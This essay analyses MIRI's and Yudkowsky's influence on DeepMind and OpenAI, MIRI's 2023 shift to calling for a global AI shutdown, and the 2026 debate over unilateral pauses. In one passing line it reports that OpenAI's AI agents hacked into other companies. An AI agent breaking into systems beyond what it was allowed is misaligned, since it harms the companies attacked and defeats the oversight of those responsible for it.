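MIRI's link to DeepMind came through a conference and an investor. Zack Davis, a longtime member of the rationalist community, mentions in *Conversation Among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* (2025) that MIRI ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly meeting on the future of AI, until another organisation bought the name in 2012. Peter Thiel, a technology investor, gave MIRI some of its early funding, according to the New Statesman (2025). Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, spoke at the 2010 summit, and Thiel became an early investor in their company. Hagey (2025) writes in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders, influenced Thiel's first AI investments and helped to connect Thiel with DeepMind.

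OpenAI's founders were partly motivated by fear of AI. In 2014 Elon Musk tweeted about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and compared building AGI to summoning a demon, which made the danger much easier to discuss in public. The next year Sam Altman arranged a dinner in Menlo Park, California, to discuss starting an AI research organisation. Musk came, as did Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who helped to found OpenAI. Paul Christiano and Chris Olah also came, and seven years later Yudkowsky dismissed or half-praised their research in the dignity post.

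OpenAI's founders also feared DeepMind. Evidence of this emerged in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to The Verge's *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head*, Musk and others at the top of OpenAI constantly feared Hassabis. This suggests that MIRI contributed indirectly to OpenAI's founding, because it helped DeepMind find money and DeepMind's progress then alarmed people into starting a rival. But fear may not have been the founders' only motive. One commenter on their worries found it strange to dread Hassabis, whose values seem ordinary and humanist, and concluded that Musk and Altman also had a strong drive to do grand things themselves.

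The strongest claim about Yudkowsky's influence came from Altman, who tweeted on 3 February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). He credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us" interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funded when few people took the idea seriously, and being "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was there for that decision, so his account of it deserves some weight. His claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else is much less credible, because it ranks him above everyone who built or funded the systems, and because Altman had an obvious reason to tease Yudkowsky, who repeatedly accused people like him of bringing about the end of the world.

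Some second-hand details support this. McGill (2025), in *How Thiel, Altman, and Yudkowsky Scripted a Self-Fulfilling Intelligence*, says Hagey's article reports that Brockman ran a LessWrong reading group at Stripe, a payments company. McGill also says Thiel warned Altman in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company to believe this stuff". If Thiel meant the belief that AI is dangerous, Yudkowsky's writing had also supplied OpenAI with employees who worried about what they were building.

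Kleske (2026), in *Rationalists*, a hostile introduction to the movement, traces OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to the rationalist community. He describes the workshops of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a training organisation close to MIRI, as a pipeline into AI safety jobs at these companies. This is weak evidence about how the companies began, because people can join a company that would have existed without them. Davis more usefully argued that Yudkowsky's ideas caught on in Silicon Valley, where the futurist Ray Kurzweil's more mystical-sounding ideas had not, because people already fluent in science and technology found Yudkowsky's credible. If he is right, MIRI's warnings were most persuasive to the people best able to build the AI it was warning about.

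### What Yudkowsky said about OpenAI's launch

In 2021, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that nothing else the people involved had done in their lives mattered by comparison. His reason was that Musk had destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation". He compared the result to people arguing over which monkey would get the poison banana, when they should have agreed that nobody should eat it. LessWrong readers debated his explanation in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* (2021).

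He told the story again in a 2023 podcast interview, an excerpt of which appears on the quotation site Quotewise. He said OpenAI came out of a conference on what to do about the risk of an AI disaster, and called this "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". In his account, the founders worried that a secret elite would get AI, while the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it. According to Big Think, he told the journalist Ezra Klein in October 2025 that on the day OpenAI launched he realised "humanity probably wasn't going to survive this".

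In these accounts, MIRI's leaders came close to saying that the warnings backfired. People heard that AI might kill everyone, took it seriously enough to hold a conference, and then started a company. But Yudkowsky blamed the people who responded badly. He described the episode as humanity showing what it would choose to do, and in these remarks he did not ask whether he could have predicted that choice or phrased the warning differently.

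If he already thought in 2015 that the launch had probably doomed everyone, it is also hard to see why MIRI spent the next six years on fairly good terms with the companies and said so little in public. He may remember the day as more decisive than it felt at the time. In the dignity post he also recalled a time when survival seemed about as likely as not, but he didn't say when that was.

People also attribute stronger admissions to Yudkowsky without citing a source. One LessWrong commenter wrote that, "by his own admission", his main achievement was to interest people in AI and help DeepMind and OpenAI get started, which made things much worse by his own standards. A sympathetic reader vaguely remembered similar remarks but could cite only a tweet about Musk spoiling the mood. In an interview for The TED AI Show, Yudkowsky said that he had tried to stop things from going terribly, that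 they were going terribly, and that "I did not get the thing I wanted." Soares, in a summary of his views, focused on what the labs should do next. He wanted DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Facebook's laboratory and Google Brain to stop making AI more capable until somebody had a plan that would probably work.

By the four-part test, Yudkowsky admitted only that he had missed his goal. He said OpenAI's launch was a cause of the failure, but the launch was Musk and Altman's plan. He did not list MIRI's conference, its introductions or the way it spread the warning among the causes, or name a better course that MIRI could have taken before 2015. In his statements about OpenAI, he harshly accused its founders of strategic failure but did not accuse himself of it.

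### The charge that MIRI never examined its mistake

In 2021, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum used Yudkowsky's tweet to criticize the whole movement. It argued that if OpenAI's launch was as harmful as Yudkowsky believed, even a small part in making AI safety popular could outweigh all the good a person had done. The essay quoted Alexander Berger, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, who had relayed the physicist Michael Nielsen's suspicion that the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI was among the biggest effects of effective altruists' worry about AI. Berger did not say that Nielsen was right or that the effect was clearly bad, but he said he had not seen the community grapple with the possibility much.

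Open Philanthropy had its own reason to be interested, because in 2017 it had given OpenAI $30 million and Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, had joined OpenAI's board. A critic on the forum thought effective altruists should have lobbied against OpenAI instead, since most people distrust powerful technology companies and would have supported regulation.

People had reasons for cooperating. A defender of the grant agreed with Yudkowsky that founding OpenAI was a terrible idea, but argued that the damage to cooperation was done by 2017, so it might have been worth paying for a board seat for somebody who understood the danger. Another reader thought Yudkowsky's attack was probably harmful because it made OpenAI and Musk, who was possibly one of the largest private funders of AI research, less likely to cooperate with people working on AI safety. A participant in *How to think about and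 deal with OpenAI* admitted acting as if a "benevolent conspiracy" had worked out which conversations would help and which would do harm. They had come to doubt that such a group existed, and now thought people needed to reason about these things in public.

Accounts differ on what MIRI's leaders privately believed about the companies. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalled Yudkowsky and Soares telling her it was naive to think DeepMind would stop dangerous research if given good reasons. Yudkowsky did not remember this and thought it unlike him. He wrote that he generally credited Hassabis with understanding more than most people, but that he might have said Hassabis could lack the power to overrule Google's chief executive. In either version, MIRI had reason to doubt that good relations with DeepMind's founders would be enough to stop dangerous research.

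A critic made the charge most fully in a 2025 LessWrong discussion, writing that the two main effects of the movement Yudkowsky had popularised were OpenAI, which Yudkowsky considered catastrophic, and funding for safety professionals, most of whom, on the critic's reading, he considered dishonest. Neither was what Yudkowsky or his sincere supporters had intended. The critic thought the dignity post should have led to an open post-mortem, and that MIRI had simply changed direction instead.

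Somebody replied that MIRI had made an important change, having been much more willing to "play along with AI companies and EAs" before 2022 and much more willing to criticise them openly afterwards. The critic answered that this was not enough unless MIRI also investigated why being agreeable had once looked like a good strategy. Otherwise it was still treating "an adversary as an environment", even though a company, unlike an environment, can adapt to what MIRI does. For example, if a company had welcomed MIRI's friends because they made it look responsible, it could look for the same benefit elsewhere once MIRI turned hostile. To anticipate this, MIRI would need to have understood why the company had welcomed its friends.

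The person defending MIRI agreed with the principle and assumed that the investigation had taken place in private. They also thought it mattered more whether MIRI was now opposing its adversaries successfully than whether it had shown the public its reasoning. That is a fair answer for someone who cares only about MIRI's results. It does little to help people decide whether to trust MIRI's judgement again, since the defender only assumed that the investigation had happened.

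Other participants disagreed about how much there was to examine. One thought CFAR needed a post-mortem more than MIRI did, because MIRI had taken on a great scientific problem with a deadline that others set, while CFAR had more control over its own success. Another wanted to know which catastrophic failures the critic meant and how MIRI had caused them, though they granted that OpenAI's existence was an obvious one. The head administrator of LessWrong said he had spent hundreds of hours on something like post-mortems, or on calling for them. The wider community had therefore done some of this work, but it was scattered, much of it in comments, and was not MIRI's own.

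In *Conversation Among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, Michael Vassar, who once ran the Singularity Institute, said the goal had always been to get people to attend to a few short arguments and check whether they held up. He claimed that he and Yudkowsky had found the general public more reasonable about this than educated elites. He said cab drivers and people in shops felt strongly that humanity should not make itself extinct, while elites tended to ask whether extinction was just the nature of things. If that was also true in 2005, MIRI spent years talking to the wrong audience. But Vassar offered no figures, and he was speaking after MIRI had already turned to the public.

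### Would the companies have come anyway?

The simplest defence of MIRI is that AI was going to attract money and talent whatever anyone wrote on LessWrong. Facebook's laboratory supports this, since Yudkowsky accused its leaders of contempt for safety, and such people are unlikely to have been persuaded by his warnings. One commenter doubted that there had ever been much cooperation to spoil. When somebody recalled that "everyone" had been trying to avoid an AI race in the early 2010s, the commenter asked who that was, and said it certainly was not Nvidia, the big technology companies or the universities.

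Readers of *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* debated what OpenAI had changed. One argued that it had created a second leading AGI laboratory, had made people expect researchers to publish their work, and had shown everyone that larger language models reliably work better. This drew new companies into the race. The same reader conceded that most of it would probably have happened eventually. Others were less sure that the effect was bad. One wrote that DeepMind had far more resources, so if it had found the same methods first, people might have had less time between seeing what AGI would look like and having it. Another thought that openness could calm a race, since a company that knows how far ahead its rivals are can take time to think about safety.

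"It would have happened anyway" is a weaker defence for MIRI than for most people, because Yudkowsky's argument depends heavily on a deadline. If MIRI's introductions and warnings brought AGI forward by three years, the alignment field lost three years of work. Yudkowsky could answer that three more years would hardly have helped with a problem he thought might take a hundred, and by his own estimates that is probably right. Someone with Christiano's view of the difficulty would consider the loss much more serious.

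The claim that MIRI opposed building AGI is also only partly true. Its founders wanted to build AGI as fast as possible until about 2003, and for some years afterwards MIRI still planned to build one, provided that it was friendly. MIRI's early readers therefore learned that AGI was possible, would be the most important event in history and had to be developed by careful people. A founder of OpenAI could agree with all of this and conclude that he should be the one to build it. A message that nobody should build AGI at all would have been harder to use as a reason to start a lab, though hardly anyone would have listened to it in 2005.

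Another defence is that people who give a warning are not to blame for those who ignore it. This seems morally right, but it does not settle whether the strategy was a good one. A chemist who publishes a warning that two household products make a powerful explosive is not guilty of the bombings that follow. But if his whole purpose was to prevent bombings, he should have thought about who would read the warning.

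One of Yudkowsky's admirers went further and counted OpenAI and DeepMind as a success. Ten years earlier, this commenter had expected AGI to come from finance or from "blind mercenary orgs" such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook. The commenter thought it much better to have OpenAI and DeepMind in front, with people who had at least heard the arguments, and credited Yudkowsky with the difference. Yudkowsky could hardly agree, since he expected a less careful rival to follow any company that held back.

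More evidence could narrow the dispute. DeepMind's early investment records might show whether other backers were ready in 2010, or whether the company would have waited years without Thiel. OpenAI's founding correspondence, some of which came out in Musk's lawsuit, could show how often the founders appealed to the risk of extinction and how often only to Google's lead. If Yudkowsky's "nascent spirit of cooperation" existed before December 2015, there should be traces of it, such as promises between laboratories to share safety work or slow down together. If nobody can find any, OpenAI had less to destroy than he thought. The best evidence on the charge that MIRI never examined its mistake would be its internal discussions from 2015 to 2022 of why it should stay on good terms with the companies.

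## MIRI's change of strategy after 2022 and whether it concedes an earlier mistake

In 2023 MIRI's leaders, who had until then mostly addressed researchers and AI companies, began appealing to governments and the general public. That March Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development, and by January 2024 MIRI had put policy and public communication above research. MIRI mostly attributed the change to new circumstances rather than to an earlier mistake, but parts of its explanation are hard to reconcile with what Yudkowsky had said about politics in 2021 and 2022.

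### The call for a shutdown

On 29 March 2023, an open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The same day, Yudkowsky explained in TIME why he had not signed it. He respected the people who had and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but he believed the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

His own proposal, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), was an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computer clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, participating states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to treat preventing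 extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange.

The cap would have to fall over the years because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year (an invented rate), a cap of a thousand chips would have to shrink to about one within ten years. Unless research on algorithms also stops, a halt of this kind can last a long time but not forever.

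Yudkowsky also said he felt "a tiny flash of hope" when friends told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing that AI might cause extinction, tend to say that maybe nobody should build it. He found this saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of trying to get the industry to take the danger seriously.

A reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum were divided, mostly over the airstrikes. One, who put the risk from AI below 20%, called bombing data centres in China insane. This reader asked how likely such a strike was to start a nuclear war and how much it would reduce the risk from AI. Another thought even a 15% risk of extinction should frighten people far more than nuclear war. A third compared the plan to the treaty against biological weapons, whose supporters presumably also expected states to use force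 in the end against a country that openly ignored it.

The critic's two questions matter because the answer depends heavily on the starting risk. Suppose a halt would cut the risk of extinction in half, and a nuclear war would kill five of the world's eight billion people. At a 10% risk of extinction, the halt saves 400 million lives on average, so it is worth having only if it adds less than 8 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war. At a 99% risk, the limit rises to about 79 points. Counting future generations strengthens the case for the halt at both levels of risk. Much of the outrage was therefore about Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger. One reader argued separately that someone whose estimate is far from that of most experts should be wary of acting on it alone, but that recommending a policy to governments is much safer, since they will hear from the other experts too.

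### MIRI's new priorities

MIRI changed its leadership that autumn, and Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, took over the top job from Soares. In *Announcing MIRI’s new CEO and leadership team*, Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had not seen many hopeful paths. He added that wider awareness of AI had since opened some social and political possibilities, which he thought Bourgon was better placed to use.

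Bourgon published the new strategy in January 2024. MIRI's first aim was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it away from careless or malicious groups. The second was to explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly to help achieve the first. Research came third. MIRI wanted governments that were not ready for a halt to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided they had to.

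Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. The first was that MIRI had lost more of its hope in a technical solution. The field, "including at MIRI", had made little progress relative to what was needed, and the newest language models had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected. In a poll that autumn, most MIRI researchers expected AGI in under ten years. The second reason was that politics looked less hopeless. The TIME article had been the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed a one-sentence statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When Bourgon attended a forum in the United States Senate, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking the guests for their P(doom), or estimated chance of catastrophe.

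Neither reason made MIRI optimistic. Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. In MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the staff wrote that they were more hopeful about agreements between governments, but only "relatively speaking".

MIRI could have come to rank a worldwide halt above a technical solution because the halt's prospects seemed better or because the technical solution's seemed worse. If it had given a technical solution a 2% chance and a halt 1%, lowering the first figure to 0.5% would have reversed the order even if its view of politics had stayed the same. (These figures are invented, as MIRI published none.) Bourgon said that MIRI's views of both had changed, but not which had changed more.

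One person at MIRI recorded a dissent in the strategy document. They agreed that MIRI could help push for regulation in the short term, but thought its real advantage in the longer run was research. They wanted technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards and ways to measure whether a system met them. They also expected to achieve more over the next one to three years by persuading company decision-makers and building agreement among academics than by hoping for strict laws.

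### A book, new teams and a request for money

MIRI was comfortably funded when it made the change. In December 2024 it reported just over two years of reserves and cancelled what would have been its first formal fundraiser since 2019. It was setting up several new teams, including a technical governance team, which works on how states could check and enforce limits on AI. A member of its communications team acknowledged that MIRI had little to show the public that year.

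The largest effort came in 2025, when Bensinger and several colleagues wrote *The Problem*, a free introduction to the danger. They did not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and they expected human extinction if anyone built superintelligence with present methods. But they wrote that governments could avert this with "a sufficiently aggressive policy response". Yudkowsky had written nothing so encouraging in the dignity post, although the sentence does not indicate how likely such a response is.

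Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed on 16 September 2025. A year later, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reported in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that it had been an instant bestseller, that its admirers ranged from the actor Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, the former adviser to President Trump, and that Representative Brad Sherman had held up a copy in Congress. This shows that the book reached well beyond MIRI's old audience and found support across party lines, which a treaty would need, but not that it moved any government closer to a treaty.

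When MIRI asked effective altruists for donations in late 2025, some wanted a list of its outputs and budgets over several years. They suspected there wasn't one because of secrecy about dangerous research. An employee replied that the main reason was instead that MIRI wanted to stay free to try unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one in detail. The employee said MIRI therefore suited donors who could accept many failures and an occasional great success, and that others should reasonably give elsewhere.

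A donor then asked which projects had succeeded and which had failed. Speaking personally, the employee called the book a "slam dunk", and said the same of the Agent Foundations research by the standards of its time. The employee also said that a large research push that had produced essentially nothing was still "absolutely the right bet", because a speculative idea had a chance of being amazing. Yudkowsky gave nearly the same defence in the dignity post. After two years of campaigning, at least one person at MIRI still did not think the old research had been a mistake.

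The campaigners also remained very pessimistic. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that in October 2026 Soares, by then MIRI's president, thought it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

### What changed from the 2022 posts

MIRI's new policy programme replaced the search it had begun in 2020 for a plan. Dying with dignity was never MIRI's strategy. Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed a comment under the dignity post explaining that the title was partly a joke, since neither a high estimate of doom nor a way of coping with it is a strategy.

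Some of Yudkowsky's earlier claims survived the change and others did not.

| Position in 2021 or 2022 | Position from 2023 | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is on course to solve alignment in time | The same, with less hope | None |
| If only the leading companies stop, somebody else destroys the world soon after | A halt has to be worldwide | None |
| The world will not agree to stop | Very unlikely, but likelier than any other plan to work | New estimate |
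| In the end nobody will listen to those who understand the danger | The public and politicians listened more than MIRI expected | Forecast that failed |
| Stirring up public fear brings a short delay and perhaps a race | Telling the public is a top priority | Reversal |

In the dignity post, Yudkowsky denied that the problem was mainly social or political, because Facebook would go ahead even if DeepMind and Anthropic held back. He could make the same argument today and still support a treaty that also binds Facebook, because the argument is only against relying on persuading two companies.

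Item 4 of the List opens by claiming that people cannot just decide not to build AGI, but it is closer to the new policy than that claim suggests. Yudkowsky allowed there that a complete worldwide halt to hardware and software progress would lift the deadline, so he already knew which agreement would be enough. In 2022 he presented the halt as a condition nobody would meet, and ten months later he asked governments to come fairly close to meeting it. The TIME plan was slightly weaker than a complete halt because it restricted the use of chips, with a cap that would fall to deal with better software.

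Yudkowsky still thought a political halt could only provide time to solve alignment, and he wrote in TIME that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years or more. He and Soares hoped that humanity would first make some people much smarter, for example by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to them rather than attempt it at our present level of ability. This position follows naturally from the technical pessimism of the List once a long halt seems possible.

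Yudkowsky's attitude to public alarm did change. In 2021 he was unenthusiastic about frightening the public, and in April 2022 he rejected a suggestion from the commenter rank-biserial to stop the world's supply of computer chips. Within a year he was calling for restrictions on chips himself. He could fairly answer that a law agreed openly between states is very different from whatever a few desperate people might do, and Forum readers who supported the TIME article cited the dignity post to make that distinction. But he had rejected rank-biserial's suggestion partly because he thought stopping the chips would not work, and he had become at least somewhat less certain of that.

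Bourgon presents the change as a response to events. He wrote that, until recently, the difficulties of such an agreement had been so obvious that MIRI had much more hope in a technical way to stop the spread of AGI. He also wrote that if an old MIRI belief or strategy turned out to be wrong, the organisation should drop it and move on. That is a good habit, but it doesn't address whether MIRI could have known better when it chose its strategy. He accepted two of the four parts of an admission of strategic failure, that MIRI had missed its goal and that its research had not delivered. He did not say that a public campaign would have been the better plan in 2015 or 2019, and his account of the difficulties implies that it would not have been.

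He did concede that ordinary people and politicians had reacted more sensibly than MIRI expected. This misjudgment matters because MIRI's low opinion of the public had been one of its reasons for not addressing them. If people would have reacted just as sensibly in 2015, MIRI had misjudged its audience for years. If they listened only because they had used a chatbot, MIRI was right to wait but failed to foresee the chatbot's effect. Yudkowsky's anecdote in TIME fits the first explanation better, since he contrasted people outside the industry with people inside it. Bourgon's emphasis on the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 fits the second.

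Bensinger has also blamed effective altruists for the earlier caution, though in 2022 he was more willing to include himself in the blame. In a post on X, he complained that they tended to be "extremely strategic and game-playing" in how they presented things instead of plainly saying what they thought.

### Praise for the humility, doubts about the skills

Many effective altruists welcomed the new strategy. One called it "rational, timely, humble, and very useful", and argued that people who could not speed up alignment had to slow down AI. Another admired the humility it must have taken for one of the first alignment organisations to put policy above research, and supposed that the decision was painful for people who had devoted their lives to finding a technical solution. These readers saw the change as a kind of admission and respected MIRI for it, though Bourgon had admitted less than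 they thought.

The people who praised the change also wondered whether MIRI could do the work. It had probably recruited its staff for their technical knowledge and optimism about alignment, and lobbying takes other skills. One reader asked how confident Bourgon was that a research organisation could influence policy at all. MIRI's charitable status also limited how far it could campaign for particular laws, so it planned to work with groups that had more freedom to do so.

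Some readers had more doubts about MIRI's manner than its expertise. One found the TIME article not professional enough, praised Bourgon's calm explanations on a political podcast, and hoped Yudkowsky would learn from them. Somebody from a group that studies how to communicate the risk replied that the article's measured effects on readers were "actually pretty good". After the book came out, a harsher critic asked how people who met disagreement with contempt could succeed at advocacy. That worry is reasonable when the aim is to win over officials and academics, who expect to argue back, but it matters less for reaching the general public, with whom a blunt style may even help.

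Readers also argued about where MIRI published. One asked why MIRI still put its main views on LessWrong when it needed to convince decision-makers and academic journals would carry more weight. Another answered that journals were ten to a hundred times slower than the press, and that posts on sites like LessWrong reached officials surprisingly often. The point about speed is weak because, as someone noted, MIRI had held these views for decades and had plenty of time to submit a paper.

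The most serious objection was that the change would do harm. The critic who raised it expected MIRI to gain little political influence but to succeed in discouraging people from technical research. That could be a great loss if Christiano is closer to the truth about how hard alignment is, because those people might have solved part of the problem, but almost no loss if MIRI is right. Nobody in the discussion gave figures for how many researchers had left or stayed away.

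### The argument over slowing down in 2026

By the summer of 2026, people inside the AI companies were asking for restraint too. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published in November, Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies wanted rules to protect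 them from competitors.

Scott Alexander, a blogger many rationalists read, had already answered that charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He pointed out that the leaders of these companies had given the same warnings before they had companies. Researchers with nothing to sell were also worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, over half gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or something similarly bad.

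If Alexander is right about the leaders, MIRI's public campaign doesn't deserve much credit for their beliefs. Several things might explain why they became willing to ask for limits in 2026. For example, the employees' letter came in the same month that AI agents from OpenAI hacked into other companies. The leaders also weren't asking for what MIRI wants. Amodei's wait is shorter than the six-month pause that Yudkowsky had declined to sign on to because he thought it too modest, though the wait would presumably apply again before each big step.

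Alexander then started a dispute with people much closer to MIRI. In *Against SURA*, posted on 31 October 2026, he compared two kinds of plan. Plan A is a global pause, hopefully lasting decades. Plan C is for a world where nobody achieves one. The companies that take alignment seriously build up a lead over the others, pause together for as long as the lead lasts, spend that time on alignment research with the help of very advanced AI, and release their system just before a careless rival catches up. Alexander supported Plan A as the first choice, but he opposed the view that companies, employees and countries are each obliged to "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA), whatever their rivals do. He thought this sacrificed Plan C for a tiny improvement in the chances of Plan A, or none.

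The dispute depends on how likely Plan C is to work, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and would give humanity an 80% chance of survival, while a well-run Plan C would give 30% without one. The overall chance of survival is 35%, of which 27 points come from Plan C. If stopping unilaterally raises the chance of a pause to 12% but lowers survival under Plan C to 25%, because the careful companies have dropped out, the overall chance falls to about 32%, and Alexander is right. Now suppose Plan C was already nearly hopeless, with a 1% chance that falls to 0.5%. Stopping then raises the overall chance from about 9% to 10%. Anyone who accepts the List should therefore care about almost nothing except the pause, and MIRI went into politics for much the same reason.

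Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied two days later in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). He thought people needed a very good reason to go on helping to build something that might kill everyone. But he granted that a global pause probably would not happen and that many of humanity's chances lay in Plan C, which he considered Alexander's strongest point. He was unsure whether alignment under Plan C was hopeless. His main disagreement was about the effect of a modest amount of SURA, since he expected, but was not certain, that reasonable versions would help even Plan C. He also thought the practical differences between the two sides were smaller than they looked.

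Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, questioned the choice that Alexander had offered. He proposed that a company stop its work on more capable systems, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody else stopped. In the example above, this might lower the chance of survival under Plan C only from 30% to 29%, and the overall chance would then rise very slightly. Irving admitted that the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really following, and that companies rarely act on such evidence.

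Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objected on moral grounds. He argued in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C was in effect the same as the cruder demand that America win the race, since both would have the good side hurry. If everyone who thought themselves good did that, everyone would race. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's answer that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second a pause among the most careful companies. So Alexander, who argued against stopping unilaterally, still preferred the kind of agreement that Yudkowsky had treated as practically out of reach in 2022.

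### Could an earlier campaign have worked?

Alexander's own history of the subject supports excusing MIRI. He wrote that the conventional wisdom from the beginning until about 2023 was that a global pause had little chance, and that ChatGPT then rightly changed people's minds. People can judge a warning about machines they use every day by extending what they already see, instead of having to trust an argument about machines that do not exist. In 2012, governments also had nothing to regulate that looked remotely like a superintelligence.

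But the conventional wisdom had hardly been tested, least of all by MIRI, which had spent those years talking mostly to technical people. Some readers did question it in 2022. A commenter on item 4 of the List, who said he was 20, thought people were wrongly concluding that nobody can slow the whole field because somebody may build AGI eventually and stopping one company may achieve little. The companies were publishing discoveries that helped all their rivals, so he thought it worthwhile to withhold even one that would have saved a rival a couple of days. Somebody replied that few groups were in the lead and that researchers had missed simple ideas for decades, so convincing one group to slow down or pay more attention to safety could have a much larger effect, perhaps "a couple years here and a couple years there".

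Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, still found the old caution common among her colleagues in November 2026. Some of them thought of the public as a wild god that was dangerous to wake, a view she did not share. She also thought stopping AI too late was a far greater danger than stopping it too much. But the caution no longer determined where all the money went. According to Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, both alignment and slowing AI down now receive substantial money and effort.

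Visibly powerful AI seems to have been necessary for a mass campaign, and nothing that happened in 2026 suggests that a bestseller about superintelligence would have influenced the Senate in 2015. But draft treaties, methods for detecting secret training of large systems, and advisers whom officials already trust all take years to develop, and this work doesn't require widespread public interest. An organisation that had spent a tenth of its budget on this preparation from 2017 would have lost little even if the public had never become interested.

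Yudkowsky's advice in the dignity post supports this criticism. He advised readers to be ready for a helpful surprise that nobody could name. One arrived within a year, when the public and politicians took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected, and MIRI was poorly placed to use it. By the time Bourgon wrote in January 2024 that MIRI had started to build the capacity for public outreach, Schumer had already asked his guests for their P(doom).

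## Readers who took the posts as an honest reckoning

MIRI depended on donors in 2022, which gave it good reason to sound hopeful. On the most favourable reading of the posts, Yudkowsky told his supporters what he believed anyway, even though this harmed him and MIRI to some extent.

Readers could take the "death with dignity" post as honest without sharing Yudkowsky's estimate of the odds. One put the chance of success at about 30% but upvoted the post, reasoning that people are more likely to converge on the truth if they say openly what they believe. Another felt calmer after reading it. A third liked the advice not to get stuck having to believe, or pretend, that some plan would work, and compared following it to "falling out of an illusion and noticing your feet on the ground".

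Other readers changed what they did. One wrote that they decided to try alignment themselves after the dignity post, together with a report from Christiano's organisation whose strategy seemed unworkable, convinced them that nobody knew what to do. They set aside four days that month to see if they could make any progress. Another decided that they could no longer leave the problem to the experts. A later commenter wouldn't have been surprised if most people who entered the field in the following year had done so mainly because of the post, since many newcomers said they had assumed MIRI was dealing with the problem. Another commenter thought this quite unlikely. The head administrator of LessWrong didn't go as far as "most", but said that newcomers he met cited it more than any other post. These impressions come from people who met the newcomers and would not have met anyone the post drove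 away.

Zvi Mowshowitz published a long response to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" on 13 June 2022, eight days after it appeared. He was at least as harsh about the safety field as Yudkowsky, and thought its work might well have done far more harm than good so far, because most of the money had in effect gone into making AI more capable. Yudkowsky did not know how to train people to notice fatal flaws, but Mowshowitz thought it shouldn't be that hard, because he had learned a substantial amount of the skill from Yudkowsky's examples over the years. He was also less convinced than Yudkowsky that every pivotal act would be as difficult as burning all GPUs, but said that if he had an easier one he thought would work, he would not write about it. Yudkowsky had likewise declined to name his real candidates, so some of the readers who valued his frankness accepted limits to it.

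Yudkowsky had something to lose by publishing the posts, which is evidence that he meant what he wrote. One reader described a brother who ignored the risk from AI specifically because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist with a cult-like following, and the posts were unlikely to win such people over. But Yudkowsky probably lost less than it seems, since many of his readers admired plain speaking and MIRI remained comfortably funded. Even a large loss would show only that he was sincere, and he could still have been wrong.

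### The April Fools' joke

Yudkowsky posted the essay on 1 April, under a title that sounds like a parody of a corporate announcement. Just before the last exchange, he explains that he wanted to give people who might panic "an easy line of retreat". His imagined questioner then asks whether it is all an April Fools' joke. He answers "Why, of course!" and calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if matters really became that desperate.

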